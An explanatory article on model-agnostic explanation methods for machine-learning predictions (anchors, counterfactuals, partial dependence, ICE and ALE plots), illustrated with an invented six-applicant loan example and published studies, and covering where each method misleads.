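# Anchors, Counterfactual Explanations and Partial Dependence Plots: What Each Explains and Where Each Misleads

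## What can be learned about a prediction from inputs and outputs alone?

Anchors, counterfactual explanations and partial dependence plots are methods for explaining the predictions of machine-learning models. A machine-learning model learns from past cases how to turn facts about a new case into a prediction. Lenders use such models to decide on loan applications, and hospitals use them to estimate a patient's risk. Each fact that goes into the model, such as income or age, is called a feature.

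All three methods treat the model as a black box. Whoever builds the explanation can enter any combination of feature values and see the prediction, but does not use the computation that produces it. *An Interpretable Probabilistic Approach for Demystifying Black-box Predictive Models* (2020) describes two common senses of "black box", one in which the observer does not know the model's workings and one in which the workings are known but beyond human understanding. The difference hardly matters here, because an explanation built only from queries is the same in both cases. A method that needs only a model's inputs and outputs is model-agnostic, meaning it works on a neural network, several hundred decision trees voting together, or a formula written by hand.

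### A loan applicant called Ana

The example throughout is an invented lender. It scores each applicant as income minus debt, both in thousands of dollars, plus 5 points for each year in the current job. It approves anyone who scores at least 50. Six people have applied, and one of them, Ana, wants an explanation.

| Applicant | Income | Debt | Years in job | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
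| Ana | 40 | 10 | 2 | 40 | refused |
| B | 30 | 5 | 1 | 30 | refused |
| C | 50 | 20 | 6 | 60 | approved |
| D | 60 | 30 | 3 | 45 | refused |
| E | 70 | 25 | 5 | 70 | approved |
| F | 90 | 50 | 8 | 80 | approved |

Ana's score is 40 − 10 + 5 × 2 = 40, ten points short. The reader can use the formula and the score column to check whether an explanation is true. The explainer, meaning whoever has to account for the refusal without opening the model, sees only the decisions, but can submit more rows of three numbers, real or made up, and get back "approved" or "refused".

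### Querying cases that never happened

With access only to inputs and outputs, an explainer can alter an input and see whether the output changes. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes this technique, called perturbation, as the usual way in which model-agnostic methods work. The explainer might keep Ana's income at 40, borrow a debt and a number of years from another applicant, and query the model with the result. The rule for generating altered inputs is called the perturbation distribution, and the explainer chooses it. Borrowing debt and years together from one real applicant keeps a combination that somebody actually has, while drawing each number separately will eventually produce people unlike anyone who ever applied. Two explainers who query the same model under different rules can therefore give Ana different explanations,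 both computed correctly.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one prediction, such as Ana's refusal, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour over many cases. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) gives the usual argument for local explanations, which is that a model may be far too complex to summarise as a whole but still behave simply enough around a single case to be explained there.

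An anchor is a set of conditions on Ana's features that is almost always enough for a refusal, whatever her other features are. A counterfactual explanation gives altered feature values that would have led to approval. A partial dependence plot shows how the average prediction changes as one feature varies across everybody. Anchors and counterfactuals are local, while the plot is global and includes Ana only as one of six people.

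People do ask these questions. In *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, Liao and Varshney (2021) describe a bank of more than 50 user questions, which they and their collaborators drew from interviews with 20 designers about 16 applications. One category is "How to still be this", which the earlier paper *Questioning the AI* (2020) defines as the changes permitted while the prediction stays the same, and another is "How to be that", the changes required for a different prediction. Liao and Varshney match anchors to the first and counterfactuals to the second, and they list partial dependence plots under "What if" and the global question "How". The bank also has categories for training data and model performance, which none of the three methods addresses.

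### Why leave the box closed?

Looking inside a model, instead of studying only its inputs and outputs, may reveal nothing that a person can use. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, built a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from three features, and even that had 941 weights, the adjustable numbers that determine a network's output. Modern networks have millions. A lender may also refuse to disclose its model, to protect a trade secret or to stop applicants from gaming the score. The person who receives the explanation is often a layperson, who would gain little from seeing the internals anyway.

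Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, add some reasons that matter more to the people who run models. A team that explains its model from its inputs and outputs alone can pick whichever model predicts best, and can replace it later without teaching users a new kind of explanation. It can compare two competing models by explaining both in the same terms. It can also fit the explanation to its readers, who vary widely in how much detail they can handle. The paper cites one case in which 41 rules were overwhelming, and another in which a user patiently worked through 29,050.

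The same paper concedes that some settings demand an exact explanation for legal or ethical reasons, and that a black box may be unacceptable there. Liao and Varshney add that on well-structured data with meaningful features, a readable model often predicts about as well as an opaque one. Loan applications are often this kind of data. If a real lender used a formula as short as the one in the table, the best explanation would be the formula itself. So a lender who could have chosen a readable model has a weaker case for explaining a model from outside than an applicant or an auditor, who cannot choose the model.

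### Sufficient and necessary conditions

"Enough for the result" and "would have changed the result" correspond to sufficiency and necessity in logic. A condition is sufficient for a result if the result always follows when the condition holds, and necessary if the result never occurs without it. Suppose a bus driver admits anyone with a day ticket or a season pass, and no one else. A day ticket is sufficient for boarding but not necessary, because pass holders can board too. But a passenger with a ticket and no pass could not have boarded without the ticket, so it was necessary in her case. Calling something necessary in a single case, with everything else unchanged, is a weaker claim than calling it necessary in general, and explanations of single predictions mostly make the weaker claim. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) similarly describes necessary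 features as those that change the prediction when altered.

With complex models "always" and "never" are too much to ask. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, replace them with probabilities. For a condition c on the input and a prediction y:

- sufficiency of c for y = P(the prediction is y, given that c holds)
- necessity of c for y = P(c holds, given that the prediction is y)

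Suppose that 100 people with day tickets try to board a bus one morning, and the driver admits 98 of them but turns away two whose tickets are torn. If 196 people board in all, the ticket's sufficiency for boarding is 98/100 = 0.98, and its necessity is 98/196 = 0.5. Both numbers would be different on another morning with other passengers. For a model, the altered inputs that the explainer generates take the place of the passengers, so a condition is "almost always enough" only relative to those inputs.

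An anchor is a condition with high sufficiency for the prediction a person received. A counterfactual gives values that are sufficient for a different prediction. With Ana's other features held fixed, the new values are enough for approval, so the refusal depended on the old ones. Watson and colleagues consider sufficiency, whether for the original outcome or the alternative, to be what matters in most applications. Partial dependence fits neither notion because it is an average, which can rise steeply even if a particular applicant's decision never changes.

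### What a refused applicant may want

Wachter and colleagues start from the position of someone like Ana, who has no particular reason to care how the model behaves for its own sake. They propose that an explanation should aim to help her understand why she got this decision, give her grounds to contest it, and show what she could change to get a different decision from the same model in future.

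An explanation can serve one of these aims and fail the others. If the lender's model used age, and Ana learned that it would have approved her at 45, she would understand the refusal a little better but could do nothing about it. To contest the decision, she needs to know which entries mattered so that she can check them for mistakes. Wachter and colleagues point out that a person who knows only that a company holds data about her may have tens of thousands of items to check. An explanation that singles out Ana's debt gives her one number to check. Contesting a decision as discriminatory is harder. A counterfactual that changes a person's race shows that the decision depended on race, but one that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant, because a counterfactual covers only some of the things on which the decision depends.

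A person who wants to change the next decision needs recourse, which is the ability to obtain a better decision by changing things within their power. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) introduced recourse as a property worth checking in any model that decides about people. A change is actionable if the affected person can make it, in the direction and amount stated. Direction matters because some features can move only one way. For example, a person can gain a doctorate but cannot lose one. Amount matters because someone earning $50,000 a year has no real recourse if a better decision requires earning $1 million. Ana can try to raise her income or pay down her debt, but her years in the job can grow by only one a year, and only if she stays.

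Some people have no recourse, meaning that no feasible action would get them the outcome they want. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (2025) calls their predictions fixed. Ustun and colleagues can certify that a person has no recourse because they work with linear models whose coefficients they know. An explainer limited to queries can try many altered versions of Ana without finding an approval, but a version it hasn't tried could still be approved.

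American lenders have long given a simpler kind of explanation. When they turn someone down, they send a short ranked list of the features that counted most against that person, called reason codes. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) discusses these as "principal reason" explanations. The list has about four items, such as "length of employment", and need not give the direction or size of any change. Official guidance suggests choosing the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below the average, either of people who only just passed or of all applicants.

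Neither method uses the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the model's decision switches. A reason code may therefore name the feature on which the applicant looks worst, even when a small improvement in another feature would have been enough for approval. A counterfactual such as "Had you earned $5,000 more, your request for credit would have been approved" is precise and useful, but it might omit another feature that counted heavily against her. Barocas and colleagues treat this as a difference of purpose, since a reason code justifies a decision the lender has already made, while a counterfactual offers guidance for the next one.

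People also want to know things that no query can reveal. In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people with little technical background, recruited from a job agency and a block of flats occupied mainly by retirees. Each had to decide whether an organisation should adopt a particular system, either one that predicts employment or a health wristband for elderly care, and could first ask anything about it. Participants who saw little risk tended to ask how the system operates, while those who saw high risk asked about the intentions behind deploying it. The study was small and designed to explore needs, not to measure how common they are. Ana may likewise want to know why the lender scores people this way at all, which she would have to ask the lender.

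### Changing an entry and changing a fact

When the explainer replaces Ana's income of 40 with a higher number, it keeps every other feature in the row the same. Wachter and colleagues make this part of their definition of a counterfactual explanation. An intervention is a change made to a feature in the world, where other features may change as a result, so its effect on the decision can be larger or smaller than the effect found by the query.

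Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give an example in which a counterfactual overstates the change needed. A lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their bank balance is at least $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 has a total of $200,000, and the counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if people in this position save 30% of their salary, a $10,000 raise also adds $3,000 to the balance. The total is then $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000, so the applicant needs a raise of only $10,000, not the $25,000 in the counterfactual.

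The quickest way for Ana to raise her income, however, may be to change employers, which would reset her years in the job to zero. Barocas and colleagues use the same two features to show that an applicant who gets a pay rise by changing jobs can still fall short of approval, while one who waits for a rise increases both income and years in the job. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that a change of career may undermine a counterfactual as a guide to future behaviour.

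Ana wants the decision itself, so any real change that moves her score far enough will do. But a patient wants to be well, and a lower predicted risk helps only if the actual risk has fallen. Padmanabhan and colleagues cite a medical model that had learned to give asthma patients a lower risk of complications, because doctors treat them more aggressively and the model didn't account for that treatment. Changing the asthma entry from "no" to "yes" would have lowered the predicted risk without helping the patient.

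## How does a partial dependence plot show a feature's average effect?

A partial dependence plot can show the lender how its model treats income in general, because it changes income alone. According to Padmanabhan and colleagues, it shows what the model would predict on average if everyone had the same value of one feature. Comparing past decisions would mix the effects of several features. For example, the lender approved C, who earns 50, and refused D, who earns 60, which makes a higher income look like a disadvantage, but D also has more debt than C and fewer years in the job.

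Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, introduced the plot to interpret models that add up many small decision trees, and pointed out that it works for any black box. Write f(v, z) for the model's prediction when the plotted feature has the value v and a person's other features have the values z. The partial dependence at v is

PD(v) = E[f(v, Z)]

where E means the average and Z stands for the other features of someone drawn at random from the whole population, whatever that person's own value of the plotted feature. In practice the explainer has only n rows of data, and averages over those:

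PD(v) ≈ (1/n) × [f(v, z₁) + f(v, z₂) + … + f(v, zₙ)]

Friedman also considered averaging only over people who have the value v. That brings back the problem with C and D. If people who earn more also tend to owe more, the curve for income will show the effect of their debts as well. Averaging over everyone avoids this, but it requires querying the model on some unlikely people, such as an applicant with F's debt of 50 and an income of 30.

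The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a grid of values for the feature.
2. Write the first grid value into that feature's column in every row, and leave the other columns alone.
3. Query the model on every altered row.
4. Average the predictions, which gives the height of the plot at that value.
5. Repeat for the remaining grid values and join the points.

### The six applicants

The explainer has access only to the model's decisions, so an approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, and the average is the share of applicants approved. With an income grid of 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70, the model returns the following.

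| Applicant | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Share approved** | 0 | 1/6 | 4/6 | 5/6 | 6/6 |

In the column for 50, for example, D has an income of 50, a debt of 30 and three years in the job, so D scores 50 − 30 + 15 = 35 and is refused. The bottom row is the partial dependence plot for income. It rises all the way, most steeply between 40 and 50, so earning more no longer looks like a disadvantage.

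### One line for each person

Each of the other rows, drawn as a line, is an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve, which shows how one person's predictions change as a single feature varies. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2014) proposed drawing these curves for everyone. Friedman had already suggested drawing a few, for randomly chosen rows, to judge how well the average represents them. The partial dependence plot is the average of the ICE curves, so anyone who has computed it can draw them without querying the model again.

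Ana's curve stays at refusal for incomes of 30 and 40 and jumps to approval at 50. No applicant's curve ever takes the value 4/6. The plot climbs gradually only because it averages six jumps at different incomes. A lender who showed Ana the plot might tell her that an income of 50 would give her a two-in-three chance of approval, but she would certainly be approved if her debt and years stayed the same. D would see the same 4/6 but be refused at both 50 and 60.

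When the output is a score or a probability, ICE curves start at different heights, which makes their shapes hard to compare. Goldstein and colleagues therefore also draw a centred version. They subtract from each curve its value at a chosen point, usually the feature's lowest or highest value, so that all the curves meet there. If the curves then fan out, the feature's effect on the prediction depends on the person's other features, which is called an interaction.

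Padmanabhan and colleagues drew both kinds of plot for a model of heart disease built from 1,189 patient records, highlighting one patient's curve against the average. For the slope of the ST segment, a reading from the heart trace, this patient's curve ran in the same direction as the average but lower throughout. For the depression of that segment during exercise, the average conceals that some patients' curves were U-shaped while others moved in only one direction.

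### When the plot recovers the feature's role exactly

Suppose the feature's contribution is simply added to that of the other features, so that f(v, z) = g(v) + h(z), or multiplied by it, so that f(v, z) = g(v) × h(z). Then:

- added: PD(v) = average of [g(v) + h(zᵢ)] = g(v) + average of h(zᵢ)
- multiplied: PD(v) = average of [g(v) × h(zᵢ)] = g(v) × average of h(zᵢ)

In both lines, g(v) is the same for every row, so it comes out of the average and leaves a constant. The plot therefore has the shape of g, shifted up or down by the constant in the additive case and scaled by it in the multiplicative case, where a negative constant turns the shape upside down and a zero constant makes it flat.

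The lender's score is additive. For income, g(v) is v. The rest of the score, 5 points per year minus debt, is 0, 0, 10, −15, 0 and −10 for the six applicants, which averages −2.5, so the average score at income v is v − 2.5. An explainer who could see scores would get a straight line rising by one point per thousand dollars, which matches the effect of income in the formula. The six ICE curves would be parallel to that line.

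The score is additive, but the cut-off at 50 means the decision is not, because a rise in income from 40 to 50 changes the outcome for Ana but not for D. A plot of the score is therefore exact, while a plot of the decision shows only an average, so a lender explaining its own model would do better to plot the score.

Friedman's paper models the income of 9,409 shopping-mall customers in the San Francisco Bay Area from their answers to 13 other questions. An additive model, which contains no interactions between features, had an average error 0.60 times that of the best constant guess. Allowing interactions reduced this only to 0.59. Because the additive model had no interactions, its partial dependence plots described each feature's contribution completely. The plot for age peaked at 45 to 54.

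### Plotting two features together

The procedure extends to pairs. The explainer sets two features at once for everyone, averages as before, and draws the result as a surface or a table. Here is the share of the six applicants approved at two incomes and two levels of debt:

| | Debt 10 | Debt 30 |
|---|---|---|
| **Income 50** | 5/6 | 2/6 |
| **Income 70** | 6/6 | 5/6 |

At an income of 50, three applicants lose their approval because of the extra debt, and at 70 only one does. Neither single-feature plot could show this difference. The interaction comes entirely from the cut-off, since adding 20 to debt lowers the score by 20 points at any income.

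Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, show how to measure the interaction between two features. In their example, the average prediction is 5. It becomes 10 when the first feature is fixed at some value, 3 when the second is, and 12 when both are. The first feature alone adds 5 and the second alone subtracts 2, so without an interaction the average with both fixed would be 8. It is 12, so the interaction adds 4.

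Friedman also analysed 13,317 garnets from around the world, estimating each stone's titanium content from its other chemicals and the kind of tectonic plate it came from. An additive model's error was 0.57 times that of the best constant guess, compared with 0.43 for a model that allowed interactions, so some features evidently worked in combination. The two-feature plots showed that predicted titanium hardly depended on gallium or zirconium when the other was at its lowest, and that the effect of each grew as the other increased. Manganese oxide and zirconium had a weaker interaction.

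The analyst still has to choose which pairs of features to plot, because a model with 397 features has 78,606 pairs. Friedman recommends first ranking the features by their influence on the predictions, then plotting the most influential ones.

### The cost in queries, and a shortcut for trees

With k grid values per feature and n rows, a partial dependence plot takes k × n model queries for one feature and k² × n for a pair. The income plot above took 5 × 6 = 30 queries. Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker (2026), in *WOODELF++*, timed the calculation on a fraud-detection dataset with 472,432 rows and 397 features. Five values per feature means up to about 940 million queries. The widely used Python library scikit-learn took almost an hour, and they estimate that it would take 19 hours with 100 values per feature. The simplest way to reduce the number of queries is to use a random sample of the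 rows, which works for any model.

For models made of decision trees, Friedman's shortcut computes the plot from the trees without going back to the data. A decision tree reaches a prediction through a series of tests, each on one feature. At a test on the plotted feature, the shortcut follows the branch that fits the chosen value. At any other test, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that went that way. The height of the plot at the chosen value is the weighted average of the predictions it reaches.

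The shortcut is only an approximation. Suppose a tree, built on the six applicants, approves people with an income of at least 60 and a debt of at most 25, and splits on income first. D, E and F reach the debt split, and only E passes it, so the shortcut gives an approved share of 1/3 at an income of 60. The full procedure sets everyone's income to 60, after which Ana, B, C and E pass, for a share of 4/6. If the tree splits on debt first, it makes the same decision for every possible applicant, but the shortcut now also gives 4/6. The shortcut's result depends on the order of the splits because the high earners here have larger debts. Liu and colleagues show that, when features are correlated, this kind of error can persist however much data there is.

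Their own algorithm, FastPD, is fast and exact. It goes through the rows once, stores what each tree will need, and then looks up any grid value. Its work grows with the number of rows plus the number of grid values, rather than with their product as in the plain procedure. FastPD took 99 seconds on the fraud data. The algorithm of Wettenstein and colleagues took about 15 seconds on an ordinary processor for either five or 100 grid values. It took 19 seconds to compute two-feature plots for every pair of features, compared with an estimated 35 days for scikit-learn.

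Faster computation also makes a finer grid practical. D's decision changes at an income of 65, which a grid of 60 and 70 cannot show. Wettenstein and colleagues describe a model of television ratings with a sharp peak at lunchtime, which disappears if the grid has one point every four hours. A tree's prediction can change only at the thresholds where it splits, so they evaluate the plot at every threshold and get the complete curve. For transaction size in the fraud model, 66 thresholds were enough, while 100 evenly spaced values still blurred the jumps.

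All of these faster methods require access to the structure of the trees. The lender could use them on its own model, but an outside explainer who can only submit queries must either use the plain procedure or train a set of trees to imitate the black box, which adds approximation error.

### Checking that a model responds in a sensible direction

People who know a subject often know whether a feature should raise or lower the prediction, even if they can't say by how much. For example, more debt shouldn't make a loan safer. A partial dependence plot lets them check at a glance whether the model's predictions move in the expected direction on average.

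Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, used partial dependence plots to examine a model that predicts whether a prostate cancer patient will be alive ten years after treatment. They surveyed five clinicians and, after further discussion with one of their clinical collaborators, settled on nine features that should only lower predicted survival as they increase, with everything else fixed. They then trained the model on 68,345 patients and drew the plots by averaging over patients it had not seen in training. As tumour stage, the blood marker PSA, or one of the two grades that describe how abnormal the cancer cells look increased, predicted survival went up as well as down. This happened even at values that many patients had, so a shortage of data does not fully explain it.

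They retrained the model under a constraint that forbids such reversals, and the new plots ran in the direction clinicians expected. Both versions scored 0.77 on a standard measure of how often a model ranks a survivor above a patient who died, where guessing scores 0.5. Accuracy alone therefore gave no reason to prefer either version. The plots gave a reason to prefer the retrained one, though they cannot prove that the clinicians' expectations were correct.

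In lending, too, the repair usually reduces accuracy only slightly. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, imposed constraints of this kind on models of loan default and bankruptcy across five public datasets. Performance on the same accuracy measure fell by between almost nothing and about 2.9%, and typically by less than 0.2% on the large datasets.

An average can rise while some people's predictions fall, so a rising plot is weaker evidence than a full set of rising ICE curves. *Talking Trees* (2025) describes a stricter test. It varies the feature from its minimum to its maximum for each row separately and gives a perfect score of +1 only if every row's prediction moves in the required direction. All six applicants pass on the income grid, because no one approved at one income is refused at a higher one.

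## When does a partial dependence plot mislead?

For the six applicants, the average approval rate rises with income, and no applicant's curve falls. In other models, the same increase in income raises the prediction for some people and lowers it for others, so the average curve may not match any individual's.

### Opposite effects that cancel out

Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases in which an outcome Y depends on three features, each spread evenly between −1 and 1:

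- if X₃ is negative, Y = 0.2X₁ − 5X₂ + noise
- if X₃ is zero or more, Y = 0.2X₁ + 5X₂ + noise

About half the cases fall in each group, so the falling and rising effects of X₂ average to roughly zero. The partial dependence plot of a model trained on these cases was almost flat for X₂, as if it hardly mattered. The ICE curves, which show each case separately, formed a cross, with half rising steeply and half falling.

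The same paper reports this pattern in a clinical trial. The model predicted depression symptoms after 15 weeks for 156 patients, who had received either cognitive therapy or the antidepressant paroxetine. The partial dependence plot for treatment was flat, but switching an individual patient's treatment changed the prediction by up to 3 points in either direction on a standard depression scale, almost a fifth of the range observed in the trial. The model generally predicted milder symptoms with therapy for married patients and with the drug for unmarried patients.

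A flexible model can also produce crossing curves by chance. To check for this, the researchers generated 19 plots from data with no interaction between treatment and the other features, and placed the real plot among them. The real plot was easy to pick out, and a random guess would have found it only one time in 20.

Nobody can inspect ICE curves for hundreds of features, so researchers have looked for a number that flags the ones worth inspecting. One common measure of a feature's importance is the standard deviation of its partial dependence plot, meaning how far the plot typically strays from its own average height. A flat plot scores zero. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2025), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations*, measure each person's curve before averaging:

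- importance from the plot = standard deviation of PD(v) as v varies
- importance from the curves = average over people of the standard deviation of f(v, zᵢ) as v varies

In the simulation, the plot's importance is about 0 and the curves' importance is about 2.9, so comparing them exposes the problem. Palar and colleagues also measure how much the curves' standard deviations differ from person to person, as a sign of interaction. That measure would miss the interaction here, because a line falling by 5 has the same standard deviation as one rising by 5. Correlating each curve with the plot can reveal such reversals, but the correlation is undefined when the plot is perfectly flat. Palar and colleagues therefore ignore the correlations and return to the curves when the plot's importance is less than 0.5% of the curves' importance. None of these measures identifies the other feature involved,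 and all of them assume that the features are independent.

Regional plots do identify it. They split the data into groups whose members have similar curves, and then show a separate plot for each group. To choose the split, one approach subtracts each ICE curve's own average, giving a centred curve cᵢ(v), and measures how far these curves lie from their mean c̄(v):

H = √(average over people i and values v of [cᵢ(v) − c̄(v)]²)

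For X₂ in the simulation, H is about 2.9 over all cases. Splitting the cases at X₃ = 0 brings H close to zero in both groups, so an algorithm that tries every possible split will find this one.

*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) describes several such methods. REPID splits the data separately for each feature, while GADGET uses one set of splits for several features. The paper also applies this idea in a new kind of model, which predicts by adding up one curve per feature and can use different curves for different groups. For bicycle rentals, the model's hour-of-day curve peaks in the morning and evening on working days and has one broad midday peak on days off. A single curve would blend these patterns. In a study, 25 participants answered questions more accurately from these curves than from heatmaps of feature pairs.

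Someone explaining an existing black box can use the regional plots but not the new model, because the new model would replace the one that needs explaining. Each extra level of splitting can double the number of curves, though, and each regional plot still averages over its group.

### An average is not one person's reason

The applicants' plot has a value of 5/6 at an income of 60. D earns 60, but the lender refused D, who would need to earn 65 to reach the cut-off (65 − 30 + 15 = 50). The plot doesn't explain the refusal. If anything, it makes an income of 60 look like a point in D's favour.

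Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, separates two effects that explain the mismatch. The standalone effect is what D's income does, on average, when given to other people. The in-context effect is what it does in combination with D's own debt and years in the job. Counting an approval as 1 and using the six applicants for comparison:

- Standalone: with their own incomes, 3 of the 6 applicants get approval. If everyone earned 60, 5 would. The effect is 5/6 − 3/6 = +2/6.
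- In context: D gets a refusal at 60. With each of the six applicants' incomes in turn, D would get approval with two of them, 70 and 90. The effect is 0 − 2/6 = −2/6.

Oh calls a feature "reversed" when the two effects have opposite signs, as they do here, but six applicants are too few for this result to pass the method's own test for chance results. The standalone effect is the height of the partial dependence plot at D's income minus the approval rate on the applicants' unaltered data. The in-context effect comes from D's own ICE curve, which the plot averages with everyone else's.

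In a model of medical insurance costs, Oh found that smoking had a large standalone effect, but that the adjustment for a person's other features changed sign at a body-mass index of 30. The average effect was therefore too large for some people and too small for others.

D's own ICE curve is a better basis for an explanation, since it shows refusal below an income of 65 and approval at 65 or above. But it covers only income, and D could also have got approval by owing 5 less. Parts of an ICE curve may describe a person who could hardly exist, and the partial dependence plot includes these parts in its average.

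### Predictions for people unlike any in the data

At an income of 30, the applicants' average includes F with a debt of 50, which is 167% of that income, though no real applicant owes more than 56%. The lender's formula still works for this combination, giving a score of 30 − 50 + 40 = 20 and a refusal. But a model trained on past applicants would be extrapolating, which means predicting for a combination of features unlike any in its training data, and its prediction may be badly wrong.

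*Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) shows how badly correlated features can distort a partial dependence plot. Apley generated 200 points close to the line x₁ = x₂ and set the outcome to x₁ + x₂², so a correct plot would be a straight line for x₁ and a curve for x₂. Apley then trained a decision tree with 100 end points. The partial dependence at x₁ = 0.2 is calculated by pairing 0.2 with every observed x₂, including values near 1. The tree had no data in that corner and its predictions there were much too high, which made the plot too high as well. The plot for x₂ was too low at low values of x₂ for the same reason.

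The same problem occurred with neural networks. Apley trained one on each of 50 new datasets, this time with noise in the outcome. Many of the partial dependence plots were too inaccurate to be useful, even though the networks predicted held-out data about as well as the noise allowed. Good test accuracy therefore doesn't show that a plot is reliable, because the test cases come from the same narrow band as the training data.

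In *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, Grömping (2020) made the same point by comparing two random forests, which average many decision trees. Both forests explained 95.3% of the variation in simulated data whose two features had a correlation of −0.9. Their mean squared errors were 336 and 133 across a grid that included the corners with no data. A linear model of the correct form had an error of 0.04, since a correct formula still holds where there are no data.

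As a partial remedy, Goldstein and colleagues suggest marking each observation's actual value on its ICE curve. In their model of white-wine quality, the curves for many low-alcohol wines turned upwards at high pH. No marks appeared on that stretch, which showed that the model was extrapolating, probably from the pattern among stronger wines. The marks show where to distrust the curves, but they don't correct the average in the partial dependence plot.

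### Marginal plots and ALE plots

A marginal plot avoids extrapolation by averaging only over people who really have a value near v:

M(v) = E[f(v, Z) | V = v]

The condition V = v restricts the average to people whose own value of the plotted feature is v or, in practice, close to v. Friedman considered this alternative, and its curve for income also includes the effect of debt.

In the lender example, the three lowest earners have an average income of 40 and an average score of 43.3, while the three highest earners average 73.3 and 65. Income therefore appears to add (65 − 43.3) / (73.3 − 40) = 0.65 points per thousand dollars. The true figure is 1, and the estimate is too low because the higher earners also owe more. In Apley's example, the marginal plot for x₁ shows roughly x₁ + x₁², because x₂ is nearly equal to x₁. The plot for x₂ looks almost the same, so neither plot shows its own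 feature's effect.

An accumulated local effects (ALE) plot, which Apley introduced in the same paper, also stays close to the real data. It averages changes in the prediction, where a marginal plot averages the predictions themselves. The steps are:

1. Divide the feature's range into intervals, usually with equal numbers of people in each.
2. Query the model twice for each person in an interval, with the feature at the lower edge and then at the upper edge. Leave the person's other features alone.
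3. Subtract the first prediction from the second, and average these differences within the interval.
4. Add up the averages from left to right.
5. Shift the whole curve up or down so that its average over the data is zero.

If the interval edges are e₀, e₁, e₂ and so on, and interval k contains nₖ people, then:

- local effect of interval k = (1/nₖ) × sum over people i in the interval of [f(eₖ, zᵢ) − f(eₖ₋₁, zᵢ)]
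- ALE at eₖ = local effects of intervals 1 to k added together, minus a constant

For a smooth model with very narrow intervals, this becomes

ALE(v) = ∫ E[∂f/∂v at (t, Z) | V = t] dt − constant

where t runs from the lowest value of the feature up to v.

Subtraction removes the other features' contributions. In Apley's example, each difference is (upper edge + x₂²) − (lower edge + x₂²), so x₂² cancels. The ALE plots were close to the true effects for the tree and for all 50 neural networks. For one feature, an ALE plot needs only two queries per person, however many intervals there are, while a partial dependence plot with 50 grid values needs 25 times as many. For a pair of features, with 50 grid values each, the partial dependence plot needs 625 times as many queries as the ALE plot.

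Unlike a two-feature partial dependence plot, a two-feature ALE plot shows only what the interaction adds beyond the two single-feature effects, so it is zero everywhere if the features don't interact.

### What an ALE plot can get wrong

The lender's approval decisions show how strange an ALE curve can be. With interval edges at incomes of 30, 50, 70 and 90, the calculation before the final shift is:

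| Income interval | Applicants | Change in approval for each | Average change | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 to 50 | Ana, B, C | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 to 70 | D, E | 1, 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 70 to 90 | F | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

An approval rate can't rise by 1.5, because it must stay between 0 and 1. The steps can add up to 1.5 because each interval contains different people, and no one takes all three steps. With edges at 30, 40, 60 and 90, each interval contains two applicants and nobody's decision changes within their own interval, so the curve is flat.

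A real dataset has thousands of people and much narrower intervals, so the choice of edges matters less, but the curve still joins results from different people. *Accumulated Local Effects (ALE)*, a chapter of an online textbook on interpretable machine learning, therefore warns against reading the curve across intervals when features are strongly correlated. Each step describes people near that value, so the whole curve does not describe one person's gradual change. If the lender plots the score instead, the difficulty disappears, because the score rises by exactly the width of each interval whichever edges are used.

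The chapter also notes that too many intervals make the curve shaky, while too few hide detail, and that ALE plots have no ICE curves to reveal opposite effects. Zhu and Apley (2025) partly fill that gap in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*. They accumulate local effects along many separate paths through the data to produce a collection of curves, then use the variation in these curves to score each feature's importance. When a model extrapolated poorly, these scores matched the known truth more reliably than scores from methods that rely on extrapolation.

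Grömping raises a more basic objection, which applies when features are both correlated and interacting. Her example is the model

f = 200 + x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 0.1x₁x₂

in which x₁ averages 10, x₂ averages 50, and their correlation is −0.9. For anyone with a fixed x₁, the prediction is a straight line in x₂ with slope −0.5 + 0.1x₁. The partial dependence plot is also straight, with the average slope of 0.5. The ALE plot bends. Its slope is 0.86 at x₂ = 40, where people tend to have a high x₁, and 0.14 at x₂ = 60, where they tend to have a low one. Grömping argues that ALE plots therefore repeat the fault of marginal plots, since the curve for x₂ changes shape because of a correlated feature.

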